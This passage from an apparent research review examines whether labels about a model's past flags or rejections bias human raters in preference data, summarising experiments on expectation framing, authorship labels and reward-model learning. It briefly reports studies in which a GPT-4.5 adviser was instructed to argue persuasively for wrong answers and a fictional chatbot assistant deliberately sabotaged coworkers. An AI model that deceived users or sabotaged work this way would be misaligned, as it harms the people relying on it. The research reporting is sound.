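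How far this applies to history labels is uncertain. The warning was a general disclaimer on every answer that didn't mention past failures, and it may have been too bland to make anyone distrust a correct answer. Two thirds of the answers were false, so suspicion was usually right. With a current model that is right most of the time, equally suspicious raters would have far fewer errors to catch and many more correct answers they could wrongly mark down. The fabrications came from a 2023 model told to make things up, and the participants were untrained. Nahar and colleagues also cite a study of news in which warnings reduced trust in authentic stories, so warnings may lower trust in correct answers in other settings.

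### What the rating is meant to record

A rater could use a record rationally and still not give her employer what it wanted. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. As an *extension* of the designers, they judge responses as the designers would if they had the time. As a source of *evidence*, they tell the designers something new, either about facts (is this dose correct?) or about what other people think (would most people find this offensive?). As an *authority*, they are a representative sample of the public, and the designers accept their decision even when they disagree with it.

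Raters who act as an extension of the designers should use the record if the designers would. Coyne's examples of this role include OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early chat-style model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when they selected raters, they mostly turned away people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If researchers like these judge their reference answers without a label saying the model was flagged, a rater who marks down flagged models will look unreliable. If the researchers want the record to count, they already have it and can apply it themselves.

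The view is most convincing for factual errors, because a wrong dose is wrong whoever notices it, and a label may help a rater notice. But the designers need the rater's evidence to be independent of what they already know. Coyne makes a related criticism of Anthropic researchers who in 2022 let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, yet discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel. This diluted the raters' judgement with the researchers' own, though Coyne allows that it may have been necessary. A flag from the developer's own tests could have the same effect. The flag is useful if it leads the rater to an error, but if she finds none and lowers the score anyway, the lower score only reflects what the developer had already flagged.

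A model's record is mostly irrelevant to what other people think of its responses. Whether people find a joke offensive doesn't depend on how often the model got its dates wrong. But if a product shows users a warning and the developer wants to predict how they will react, raters should probably see the same warning.

The authority role is harder. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. A group with the right to decide this seems entitled to relevant facts, including the model's past failures, much as a jury is entitled to evidence. But the developer, which has promised to accept the group's decision, could steer it by choosing which failures to mention. The group would need some say over what it is told, which contract raters don't normally have.

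Raters may not know which role they have. Coyne quotes InstructGPT instructions that asked raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and points out that this leaves open whose idea of harmless they should apply. An unexplained history label would add to the confusion. One rater may take it as background and ignore it, another may treat it as a hint to look harder for faults, and a third may think the company wants lower scores.

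## What experiments with labelled AI systems show

The three views disagree about whether information about an AI system changes how people judge it, and whether negative information makes them judge it more harshly. Most of the evidence so far concerns papers, essays and grant proposals written by people. Raters may react differently to a flagged chatbot because they have no author to pity or resent, and they probably already have opinions about AI.

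Several research teams have varied what people learn about an AI system while keeping the system the same. Participants judged a model they had worked with, their own performance, a piece of text, a single answer or AI systems in general. The effects depend heavily on which of these they judged.

### The landing-page experiment

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 American workers through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each worked with one of six models, three GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

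Participants first saw a landing page that gave a model's name and release year, scored its reasoning, speed and creativity from 1 to 4, and compared it with others in its family. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of participants, a more capable model for another third, and a less capable one for the rest. Someone in the last group might have used GPT-5 after reading that it was GPT-3.5, for example. Everyone had to pass a three-question check on the page before continuing.

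They then did three tasks with the model: recreating a target image, writing to an employer about a sales job and inventing funny acronyms. Questionnaires before and after asked how useful and easy to use they found the model, and how intelligent it seemed. The average ratings before use were:

| What the page did | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold the model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
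| Described it accurately | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold it | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was a Cohen's $d$ of 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. As in the experiment with Hannah, a gap between a good label and a bad one combines a bonus with a penalty. The group with the accurate page helps to separate them. On intelligence, the undersold group was 0.53 standard deviations below the accurate group, while the oversold group was only 0.12 above it, so most of the gap came from the unflattering page. On usefulness, neither group differed clearly from the accurate one. (The accurate page was itself a label, and a third of the people in that group read about a weak model, so they don't show what people think when they have read nothing.)

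According to one sentence in the paper, participants answered the first questionnaires before they saw the landing page, in which case the page couldn't have caused these gaps. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper puts the page first and the questions refer to "this chatbot".

### How much of the gap survived

Ratings made before use show only that participants believed what the page said. Raters score a response after reading it, so the ratings participants gave after working with the model matter more. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed after use but didn't close. Ratings rose in the undersold group, fell in the oversold group and fell slightly in the accurate group.

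However, they don't report the size of the remaining gap or a significance test on the difference between the groups after use. Their main chart shows how much each group's ratings changed. The appendix compares the groups only before use, and its chart of ratings after use combines all three groups. The evidence that the gap persisted is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the initial gap.

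The more a page had undersold the model, the more the model's ratings rose, and the more the page had oversold it, the more they fell. But the same pattern would appear if the page had lost all its influence by the end, because everyone would then reach similar opinions and those who had started lowest would have risen the most. The pattern is good evidence that people updated their opinions, but it can't show that they updated too little.

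The page's lasting effect could also be larger than the remaining gap. A page can undersell only a fairly good model, so 36 of the 54 people in the undersold group used one of the two best models, while 36 of the 54 in the oversold group used one of the two weakest. If impressions had followed quality alone, the undersold group should have finished with the higher ratings.

GPT-5 scored each finished product, and people who actually had better models produced better products ($p$ = 0.003), while the landing page made no clear difference ($p$ = 0.51). The model's tier accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores and the page for about 1%. These scores are noisy, though. Human raters who didn't know which model or page was involved agreed with GPT-5 about as well as with one another, with correlations of only about 0.3.

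Quality also poorly predicted whether a participant's opinion of the model would rise or fall. A rise of one standard deviation in quality went with a change of −0.01 standard deviations in perceived usefulness and 0.11 in perceived intelligence, and chance could explain both. The same rise in how well the model had met expectations went with changes of 0.47 and 0.50. This stronger link is not very surprising, since saying that a model exceeded expectations is already a way of giving a good opinion of it. Participants also used only one model each and had nothing to compare it with, whereas paid raters see responses from many models and have a better basis for judging quality.

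On the acronym task, the undersold group was the most satisfied. On a scale from 1 (the model fell short of expectations) to 3 (it exceeded them), their average rating was 2.37, compared with 2.06 in the oversold group. This may be because they had better models, but low expectations are also easier to exceed. A bad label might therefore lower ratings of how good a response is while raising ratings of how it compared with expectations.

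### From impressions to votes

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their experiment doesn't test this, because participants gave an overall impression of a model after a long session and never scored individual responses or chose between two. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard the researchers mention, normally hides the names of the two competing models until the user has voted, so a model's reputation can influence a vote only if the user recognises its style.

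The participants also judged different text. On the acronym task, people in the oversold group sent more and shorter messages than people in the undersold group, apparently asking repeatedly for something better, while the undersold group contributed more ideas of their own. The oversold group's final acronyms were closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 against 0.17 on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of the difference in impressions could therefore come from different conversations, which can't happen when a rater scores a finished response.

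Still, the experiment is relevant to raters who chat with a model for a while and then give it an overall score. A label shown at the start could change what they ask as well as how they judge the answers.

### A bad record that people mostly discounted

The description most like a history label comes from an experiment that used no AI. In *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), participants wore electrodes and identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They believed that an AI system was adjusting the pace of the task to their stress levels for half of the trials, but the pace was random throughout.

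Of the 64 people in the analysis, 33 read that the system had previously "decreased task performance" and raised stress among its users, and that it was unreliable and risky. The other 31 read that it had improved performance, reduced stress and was reliable. The negative description therefore gave the system a bad record with earlier users.

People expected the AI to help anyway. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI switched on and 130 with it off. The description made no clear difference to this. Kloft and colleagues conclude that people have a general bias in favour of AI assistance that a negative description doesn't easily overcome.

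The bad description may still have lowered ratings. When asked whether the AI would improve, or had improved, their overall performance, the group given that description answered about 0.46 points lower on a 7-point scale, with a 95% interval from a full point lower to 0.06 points higher. (These figures are double the published ones, which measure each group's distance from the midpoint between them.) After the task, this group also rated the system lower on average on all ten questionnaire measures. The only clear difference was in whether the AI had made the task easier, which averaged 3.36 against 4.19, a $d$ of about −0.5. The ten measures overlap, and one clear difference among ten could be luck, but the experiment is too small to rule out a sizeable penalty.

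A follow-up suggests that some people had not taken in the negative description of the AI. All 90 people in the analysis read the description online and answered questions about it, but only 46 had to answer every question correctly before they could continue. Those 46 expected less of the AI than the other 44 did, with an average of 4.59 against 5.11 on a scale where 4 means it makes no difference ($d$ of about −0.5). They also no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI than without it.

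A label may have little effect because people barely read it. That seems likely for a banner raters see hundreds of times a week, but less likely for a notice they have to acknowledge.

Both groups were still slightly optimistic about their overall performance. When asked why, many described AI as a natural helper. One person expected it to assist because "it will be programmed to do the task, and I am not". Paid raters see AI make mistakes every day, so they may have less of this goodwill to offset a bad report.

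These participants were mostly judging how well they themselves would do, and the sham system produced no work they could inspect. The experiment therefore can't test whether people disregard a label once they read a response.

### Good descriptions, and a warning about disappointment

In an earlier pair of experiments, reported in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles. Some participants believed that an AI was adapting the difficulty to their errors, some that it was adapting the difficulty to their heart rate and expression, read through a webcam, and some that nothing was adapting it. There was no such adaptation, and everyone got the same puzzles. The analysis of the first experiment covers 255 people.

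People who believed in the error-based AI expected to do better than people without an AI ($d$ of about 0.5), and afterwards thought they had done better (about 0.35). The webcam story had no clear effect in this experiment. It raised people's ratings of their own performance in a second experiment, where 100 people tried both the supposed AI and ordinary puzzles. Neither story clearly changed how many puzzles people got wrong.

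Average confidence ratings fell with experience, from 4.12 to 2.93 on a 7-point scale. The fall was about the same in every group, so working on the puzzles didn't noticeably reduce the advantage of the error-based description. In the landing-page experiment, however, use narrowed the gap. The results may differ because people using a real model could see what it produced, while puzzle solvers had few ways to discover that their AI was doing nothing.

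Kosch and colleagues also describe an experiment by Michalco and others in which players saw good, neutral or bad ratings of a video game before trying it, much as a rater might see a label about a model's history. Good ratings could raise a player's own rating if the game lived up to them, but players judged a disappointing game more harshly after seeing good ratings. A flagged model that writes an excellent answer could similarly benefit from exceeding low expectations, though the description of the experiment doesn't establish that bad ratings helped good games.

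Negative descriptions can do harm in some settings. Kloft and colleagues mention work by Halbhuber and others in which gamers who were led to expect delays in the game's responses performed worse and enjoyed the game less.

### Labels that reveal AI authorship

Experiments on AI authorship are closer to a rater's job, because people judge a finished text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgements from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker chose the better of two texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and some had the labels swapped.

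| Type of text | Chose the human's text, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The labels shifted choices by about 15 to 22 percentage points compared with no labels. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as over 30%, which is a relative change (64.8 is about a third more than 48.8). In the Bradley–Terry formula, this shift is equivalent to changing the difference between the two texts' scores by 0.6 to 1.0, which is more than the half-unit penalty in the earlier example of a flagged response.

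The unlabelled pairs are an imperfect baseline, because those workers first had to guess which text a human had written, and their guesses may have influenced their choices. Comparing correct with swapped labels avoids this problem and shows a swing of 32 to 37 points for the same texts. But every labelled pair had both labels, so this swing includes a bonus for "Human Generated" as well as a penalty for "AI Generated". The texts were also nearly tied without labels, and a small bias changes the most choices when preferences are that close.

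Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some read nothing about the author.

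On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference to this effect compared with no label (+0.1 points, interval −1.7 to +2.0) and little compared with the human label (−1.0 point, interval −2.9 to +0.8). Judgements of the messages' accuracy didn't differ significantly either. Disbelief in the label can't explain these results, since about 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it. Among older participants, however, messages with the AI label were about 3 points less persuasive than those with the human label.

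The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the results. Zhu and colleagues showed the labels side by side on texts that workers otherwise found almost equally good, so a label could act as a tiebreaker. Gallegos and colleagues showed each person one message, which is more like an absolute rating. They also described the AI as an expert, which might offset any dislike of AI. Finally, a reader can find a text poorly written and still be persuaded by it, though this wouldn't explain why judgements of accuracy stayed the same.

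The side-by-side layout seems the most important difference, which would fit the suggestion that conflict-of-interest declarations stand out more when people see several in a row. If the layout explains the results, a history label could affect ratings more when it appears on only one of two responses than when a rater scores a single response on its own.

People often think less of work labelled as AI-made, though persuasion may be an exception. Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which people preferred human content in news, public health messages, appeals for donations and social media posts. Kloft and colleagues cite a similar finding about art.

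### Why "made by AI" differs from "flagged before"

People who rate chatbot responses usually know that an AI wrote all of them, so they would learn nothing from an "AI Generated" label. The label would also apply to both responses in a comparison, so any penalty would cancel out.

The reasons people dislike AI authorship may not apply to ratings of flagged or rejected models either. Zhu and colleagues suspect that "human ego" plays a part, because people don't want to concede that AI can match them at creative work, but a rater choosing between two AI responses has no human author to defend.

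Unlike an authorship label, a flag means that somebody found a fault, so it could lower scores even among people who like AI and don't object to its writing. The shift of 15 to 22 points shows that two words above a text can change many pairwise choices, but the effect of a history label could be larger or smaller.

### When one AI's misconduct counts against others

A flag on one model might also affect the ratings of other models. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted its coworkers' jobs. In the other, it followed standard procedure and downloaded ordinary software.

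Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally, for example by doing something illegal, and how likely such assistants were to do so in general. On a 7-point scale, the misconduct raised the rating of the chatbot itself from 2.63 to 4.53, and the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. The rise for chatbots in general was nearly two thirds as large as the rise for the chatbot itself, with a $d$ of roughly 0.9. A human assistant's misconduct also raised the rating of human assistants in general, from 2.67 to 3.49. This rise was smaller than the one for chatbots in general, but the difference could be due to chance.

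In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. An AI's misconduct still damaged opinions of AIs, but a human's misconduct no longer affected opinions of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are.

Sabotage is an extreme kind of bad record, and a flag for inaccuracy is closer to an ordinary failure. Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments on such failures by Longoni and others, with over 3,000 participants. When an AI made a wrong decision in a government welfare programme, people thought worse of other AIs doing similar work. The effect was weaker when a human official made the mistake.

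If this happens with ratings, a flag on one response could lower the absolute ratings of unflagged responses in the same batch. In a pairwise comparison, it would narrow the gap between the flagged response and its rival, because raters would distrust both to some degree. But the participants in these experiments read short stories and had no work to assess. Their answers show how a reputation spreads when people have little other information, which is when labels should have the strongest effect on every view.

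### Learning that an assistant is always wrong

The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offer the most direct evidence on whether people judge a model's next answer more harshly because of its record. Participants experienced the model's mistakes themselves rather than learning about them from a history label.

Psychology students first answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser run by GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. The adviser argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

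In the first experiment, with 123 students in the analysis, everyone learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, with 128, nobody did. The share of students who accepted the adviser's answer to the fifth question was:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
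| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

A bad record reduced acceptance of the adviser's answer by 34 percentage points among students who could see the record, and had almost no effect on those who couldn't. Even after being shown four mistakes, most students accepted the adviser's answer to a fifth question. The researchers had picked a question each student felt unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

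A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also made it much harder for the adviser to change students' minds on the fifth question, which they had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Among students who saw the correct answers, the adviser talked 67% out of their answer when its record was good and 21% when it was bad. Among those who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

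Some students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. Fewer of them accepted it, but the record still affected those who had seen the correct answers. Of these students, 25% accepted the hint after a good record and 6% after a bad one. So people can take a record into account without any conversation or explanation.

The results without correct answers fit poorly with the view that raters judge mainly the response they are given. These students were given a full argument and often couldn't tell that it was wrong. They did better when they knew more. On the first question, which they had answered with high confidence, a disagreeing adviser convinced 84% when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This supports the view's condition that raters need to be able to check the work.

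The experiments give more support to the view that an adviser's record is useful evidence. In the third experiment, students who had seen the adviser fail were much better at resisting a false answer. But a bad record can also make people distrust correct answers. In the first experiment, the adviser's final answer was right for about half of the students. A bad record reduced the adviser's effect on confidence by 28 percentage points more when the answer was true than when it was false ($p$ = 0.042).

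This is only weak evidence, because the researchers had predicted the opposite and found no significant difference in how often students switched. If the effect is real, it contrasts with the effect of warning people about false AI answers, which hardly changed their ratings of correct ones. Seeing an AI fail four times out of four gives people a reason to reject its next answer without weighing it, which a mild warning does not.

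Students' opinions of the adviser didn't always match how much they relied on its answers. When students weren't given the correct answers, they still reported that the adviser with a perfect record had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they were no more likely to accept its final answer. This is another reason not to assume that people's overall impressions of a model predict how they vote on its responses.

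Accepting an answer is also different from scoring it, since a rater can give a wrong answer a high score for clarity or accept a right one but find it badly written. And these students learned the record from experience, which may affect people more than reading it in a line of text. But a stated record seems to have some effect, since Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate.

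### Effects by type of information

Two conference papers that Morabito and colleagues cite may be even closer to the question. They report that Sun and others (2026) found that cues about what to expect raise or lower evaluations regardless of actual quality. The paper's title refers to judgements by both humans and language models. Pfeuffer (2026) studied how labels about an AI product's trustworthiness affect how people perceive it. Such a label is a verdict on the product, like a flag and unlike the label "AI Generated". Morabito and colleagues give no sample or effect size for either paper, and neither title mentions a past flag or rejection.

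The table lists the main results for which the researchers reported the direction of the effect. Negative values mean that people judged the AI or its work less favourably.

| Information people had | What they judged | Direction | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page underselling the model, compared with overselling it | Impression of the model before use | Lower | $d$ = −0.43 for usefulness, −0.66 for intelligence | Morabito and colleagues |
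| The same pages | Impression after three tasks | Reportedly still lower | Not reported | Morabito and colleagues |
| System had harmed earlier users' performance, compared with helped it | Own performance with the AI | Lower, but could be chance | −0.46 points out of 7 (−1.00 to 0.06) | Kloft and colleagues |
| AI adapts to your errors, compared with no AI | Own performance, after the task | Higher | $d$ ≈ 0.35 | Kosch and colleagues |
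| "AI Generated" beside "Human Generated", compared with no labels | Choice between two texts | Fewer chose the text labelled as AI | −15 to −22 percentage points | Zhu and colleagues |
| Written by an expert AI, compared with no label | Policy support after reading | No clear change | 0.1 points out of 100 (−1.7 to 2.0) | Gallegos and colleagues |
| One chatbot's sabotage, compared with normal work | Morality of chatbot assistants in general | Worse | About 1.2 points out of 7 | Manoli and colleagues |
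| Four wrong answers, compared with four right ones, with corrections | Whether to accept the next answer | Lower | −34 percentage points when unsure, −46 when confident | Jones and colleagues |
| The same records, without corrections | Whether to accept the next answer | No clear change | −1 percentage point when unsure, +10 when confident | Jones and colleagues |

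## How rating chat responses differs from reviewing papers

The closest experiment on history labels is the resubmission trial, in which novice reviewers scored a paper lower after reading that another conference had rejected it. Raters of chat responses do a similar job under very different conditions. Some of the differences should make a label affect raters more than the rejection notice affected reviewers, and others should make it affect them less.

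| Feature | Resubmission trial | Rating chat responses | Likely label effect, compared with the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and time | A full research paper, with days to read it | Often a few paragraphs, sometimes with only minutes to judge them | Larger under tight deadlines |
| Ease of checking | Low, since claims rest on experiments and proofs | Anything from a bread recipe to tax law | Smaller when a quick search settles the matter |
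| Expertise | Students trained in the field | Laypeople as well as specialists | Larger for laypeople on technical topics |
| Items per person | One | Many in a session | Unclear |
| Guidelines and checks | A review form, with no correct score | Detailed instructions, sometimes with reference answers | Smaller, if the designers wrote the reference answers without seeing the label |
| Pay and audit | No pay, but a chance of an invitation | Pay, with the risk of losing work | Larger if raters worry about disagreeing with the company |
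| What the bad news implies | A leading conference said no, as it does to most papers | Depends on who flags responses and how often | Larger for a rare flag from an expert, smaller for a crude filter |
| Subject of the label | The same paper | Often the model's earlier responses | Smaller |

The last column is mostly deduction, since nobody has varied these conditions one at a time while showing people a history label.

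Perhaps the biggest difference is that raters have less time. A reviewer who spends four hours on an 8,000-word paper has almost two seconds per word. Fortune reported that contractors working on Bard had deadlines as short as three minutes, which gives a rater 0.6 seconds per word for a 300-word answer. After reading the answer once, she has perhaps two minutes left to check facts and choose a score, which is enough time to look up a water temperature but not to research a tax rule.

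A rater may also see the same label hundreds of times. She could stop noticing it or learn how well it predicts a bad response, but learning requires feedback. Students who had a consistently wrong AI adviser became more sceptical only if they found out the correct answers, and raters seldom find out whether a flagged response was bad.

Raters work for pay, and platforms monitor them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on the research platform Prolific, so a rater who displeases researchers there can lose access to later jobs. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a large comparison of chat models, paid participants £9 an hour and used software to warn them about lazy messages. Fewer than 1.6% were removed for receiving three warnings. Checks like these catch laziness but not bias, because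 a rater who conscientiously marked down every flagged response would pass.

The pressure to agree with an earlier verdict may affect many raters at once. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that AI companies often rely on a few vendors, whose workers share the same rules, tools and schedules. Their hypothesis is about the effects of stress on raters, not the effects of labels that show an earlier verdict on the model. They have no data on raters' choices, and they acknowledge that most public evidence on working conditions comes from content moderation.

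A flag on a chat response can also be stronger evidence of low quality than a paper's rejection. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of the papers it receives. If a company flags only 2% of responses, and the flags are usually right, a flag could justify a larger drop in score than a rejection would. A label about the model's earlier responses is weaker evidence than either a flag on the response itself or a paper's rejection.

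On balance, telling raters that a model has a bad record should lower their scores for an easily checked answer by less than the rejection notice lowered the scores of papers. The drop could be larger than it was for papers if a hurried layperson is told that an expert rejected the very answer they are rating.

### Comparing two responses instead of scoring one

Reviewers give each paper a score, whereas raters often choose between two responses. If only one response is labeled as coming from a previously flagged or rejected model, a penalty for the label can make that response lose a comparison it would otherwise have won. If both are labeled and lose the same amount, the penalty cancels out.

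The penalty cancels out only if it is equal for both responses. A label that lowered ratings of bad responses but not good ones, as the warning about false AI answers did, would widen the rating gap between a good and a bad response from the same model.

When raters compare two responses, a label on a particular response usually applies to only one of them, so any effect it has on the scores doesn't cancel out. The same is true of a label on a model when the other response comes from a different model, as was common in the NVIDIA dataset, which has responses from 17 models.

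Suppose only one response carries the label, and the label lowers its score on the Bradley–Terry scale by 0.4. This size is assumed, but plausible. If the 42% from the resubmission trial is loosely treated as a win rate, it is equivalent to a penalty of 0.32. The labels "AI Generated" and "Human Generated" shifted choices by the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.0.

| Flagged response's chance of winning without the label | With a penalty of 0.4 | Change in percentage points |
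|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | −10 |
| 60% | 50% | −10 |
| 75% | 67% | −8 |
| 90% | 86% | −4 |
| 95% | 93% | −2 |

Most of the damage from the penalty occurs in close pairs. The same penalty changes about four times as many choices when the flagged response would otherwise win 50% of the time as when it would win 95% of the time. It also makes any flagged response that would otherwise win between 50% and 60% of the time lose more often than it wins.

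Raters can split evenly between two responses that are almost equally good, in which case it hardly matters which one a rater picks. But they can also split evenly between two responses that differ a lot.

### Close calls and hidden differences

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are similar in quality from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. A fluent answer with a subtle but serious error may win half of its comparisons against a correct one because half of the raters miss the error. The standard Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

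Xing describes a rater's choice with the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here $p$ is the probability that she picks a given response, and $\Delta$ is how much better that response is on careful reflection. The attention multiplier $\beta$ is how strongly that difference affects her choice, and $\eta$ covers anything else that affects it, such as the order of the responses. A penalty from a history label would be part of $\eta$. The left-hand side is in the same units as Bradley–Terry scores.

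Suppose the flagged response is better by $\Delta = 1$ and the label contributes −0.4. An attentive rater with $\beta = 1$ picks the flagged response 73% of the time without the label and 65% with it. A hurried rater with $\beta = 0.25$ picks it 56% of the time without the label and 46% with it. The label makes the hurried rater pick the worse response more often than the better one, because haste reduces the effect of quality but not the effect of the label.

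That last assumption may be wrong. A hurried rater might skip the label too, just as some people in the follow-up to the sham-AI experiment seem to have skipped the system's description. A label might also raise $\beta$ by prompting her to check the facts. The label improves the data if it mainly raises $\beta$, but biases them if it mainly makes $\eta$ more negative.

People also differ in how strongly quality affects their choices. Xing reanalysed a perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their estimated $\beta$ ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step of difference. A penalty of 0.4 would offset almost a full step of quality for the least sensitive person, but only about a seventh of a step for the most sensitive. Judging chat responses is a different skill, but raters probably vary in a similar way.

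### How often raters call a tie

In the experiment by Petrova and colleagues, 23,404 people in the UK and US talked to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice. They picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall. They declared ties in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences in safety. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information. Under either explanation, people had little evidence of their own about safety, so a notice that one model had failed a safety check could strongly affect their judgments. The software also favoured pairings with uncertain outcomes, which may have made ties more common than in a random sample.

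Petrova and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores in ordinary Bradley–Terry units, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are in the ratio

$$e^{d/2} : \nu : e^{-d/2}$$

where $\nu$ is larger for qualities on which people often declare ties. For an even pair with a 10% tie rate, a penalty of 0.4 lowers the labelled response's chance of winning from 45% to 36%. With a 65% tie rate, the chance falls only from 17.5% to 14%. In this model, frequent ties soften the penalty.

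Ties would not soften the label's effect if raters used the label as a tiebreaker. If one in five raters who would have called a tie on safety instead chose against the flagged response, its share of losses would rise by 13 percentage points. Some interfaces also don't allow ties. The comparison scale in the NVIDIA dataset had no zero, so raters who saw no difference still had to lean one way, and a label would have given them an easy reason to do so.

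Low tie rates for the overall winner don't prove that people had strong preferences. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a later account of the same project with over 50,000 decisive votes, no method could predict the winner from the conversation more than about 66% of the time. Predictions were good when one response was clearly better but poor when the two were close. Prolific doesn't know whether the choices it couldn't predict reflect real preferences that its measures missed or inconsistent judgments, because it hasn't yet asked the same people to judge the same pairs twice.

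Close contests also seem to be getting more common. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided by surface qualities, such as length or flattery, has risen from 6.6% towards 9% as models have become more alike. The same penalty for a negative label would therefore change more votes.

### Unstable ratings and swapped choices

People sometimes give very different ratings when they judge the same thing again. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated and nearly repeated items in two public datasets. In one of them, PRISM, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of their similar pairs. Only 20% of all 683 pairs differed by that much, so the higher figure probably reflects people who contributed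 few pairs.

In the other dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. When preferences are unstable, a label may well sway raters who make up their minds on the spot using whatever stands out, but it won't sway those who answer at random.

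Wu tested raters for choice blindness, psychologists' term for failing to notice that someone has switched your choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses. After four of those choices, the next page showed the response they had turned down, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain the choice. They didn't object in 182 of the 200 cases (91%).

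One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

People remembered more than the 91% suggests. In 69 of the 200 cases, their explanation matched the response they had actually chosen, so they seem to have remembered some of their original reasons. In another 42 cases, the explanation drew on the response they had rejected, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. The page also showed only one response, without the letter A or B, whereas professional rating tools often keep both responses visible.

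Wu's experiment gives companies a reason not to assume that a rater's sensible justification rules out bias. About a fifth of the justifications after a swap used details of a response the person had rejected, so people can sincerely give good reasons for a choice they never made. The experiment doesn't measure a label effect, though, because missing a swap is different from being influenced by a label.

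### What a reward model learns from a label it can't see

A history label is an example of *hidden context*, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as information that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper proves that standard training then ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives across all the hidden contexts. Suppose an evenly matched response carries the label in half of its comparisons, and wins 40% of those and 50% of the others. The reward model then learns to treat it as winning 45%.

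The reward model can apply the penalty to new responses only if it detects the flagged model's style, and models' styles differ enough to make this possible. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that correctly identified 97% of the time which of five chat models had written a text. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, reached 81% with models from eight families, where guessing would give 12.5%. Accuracy was still 56% after they had an AI model paraphrase the responses and then removed formatting and punctuation.

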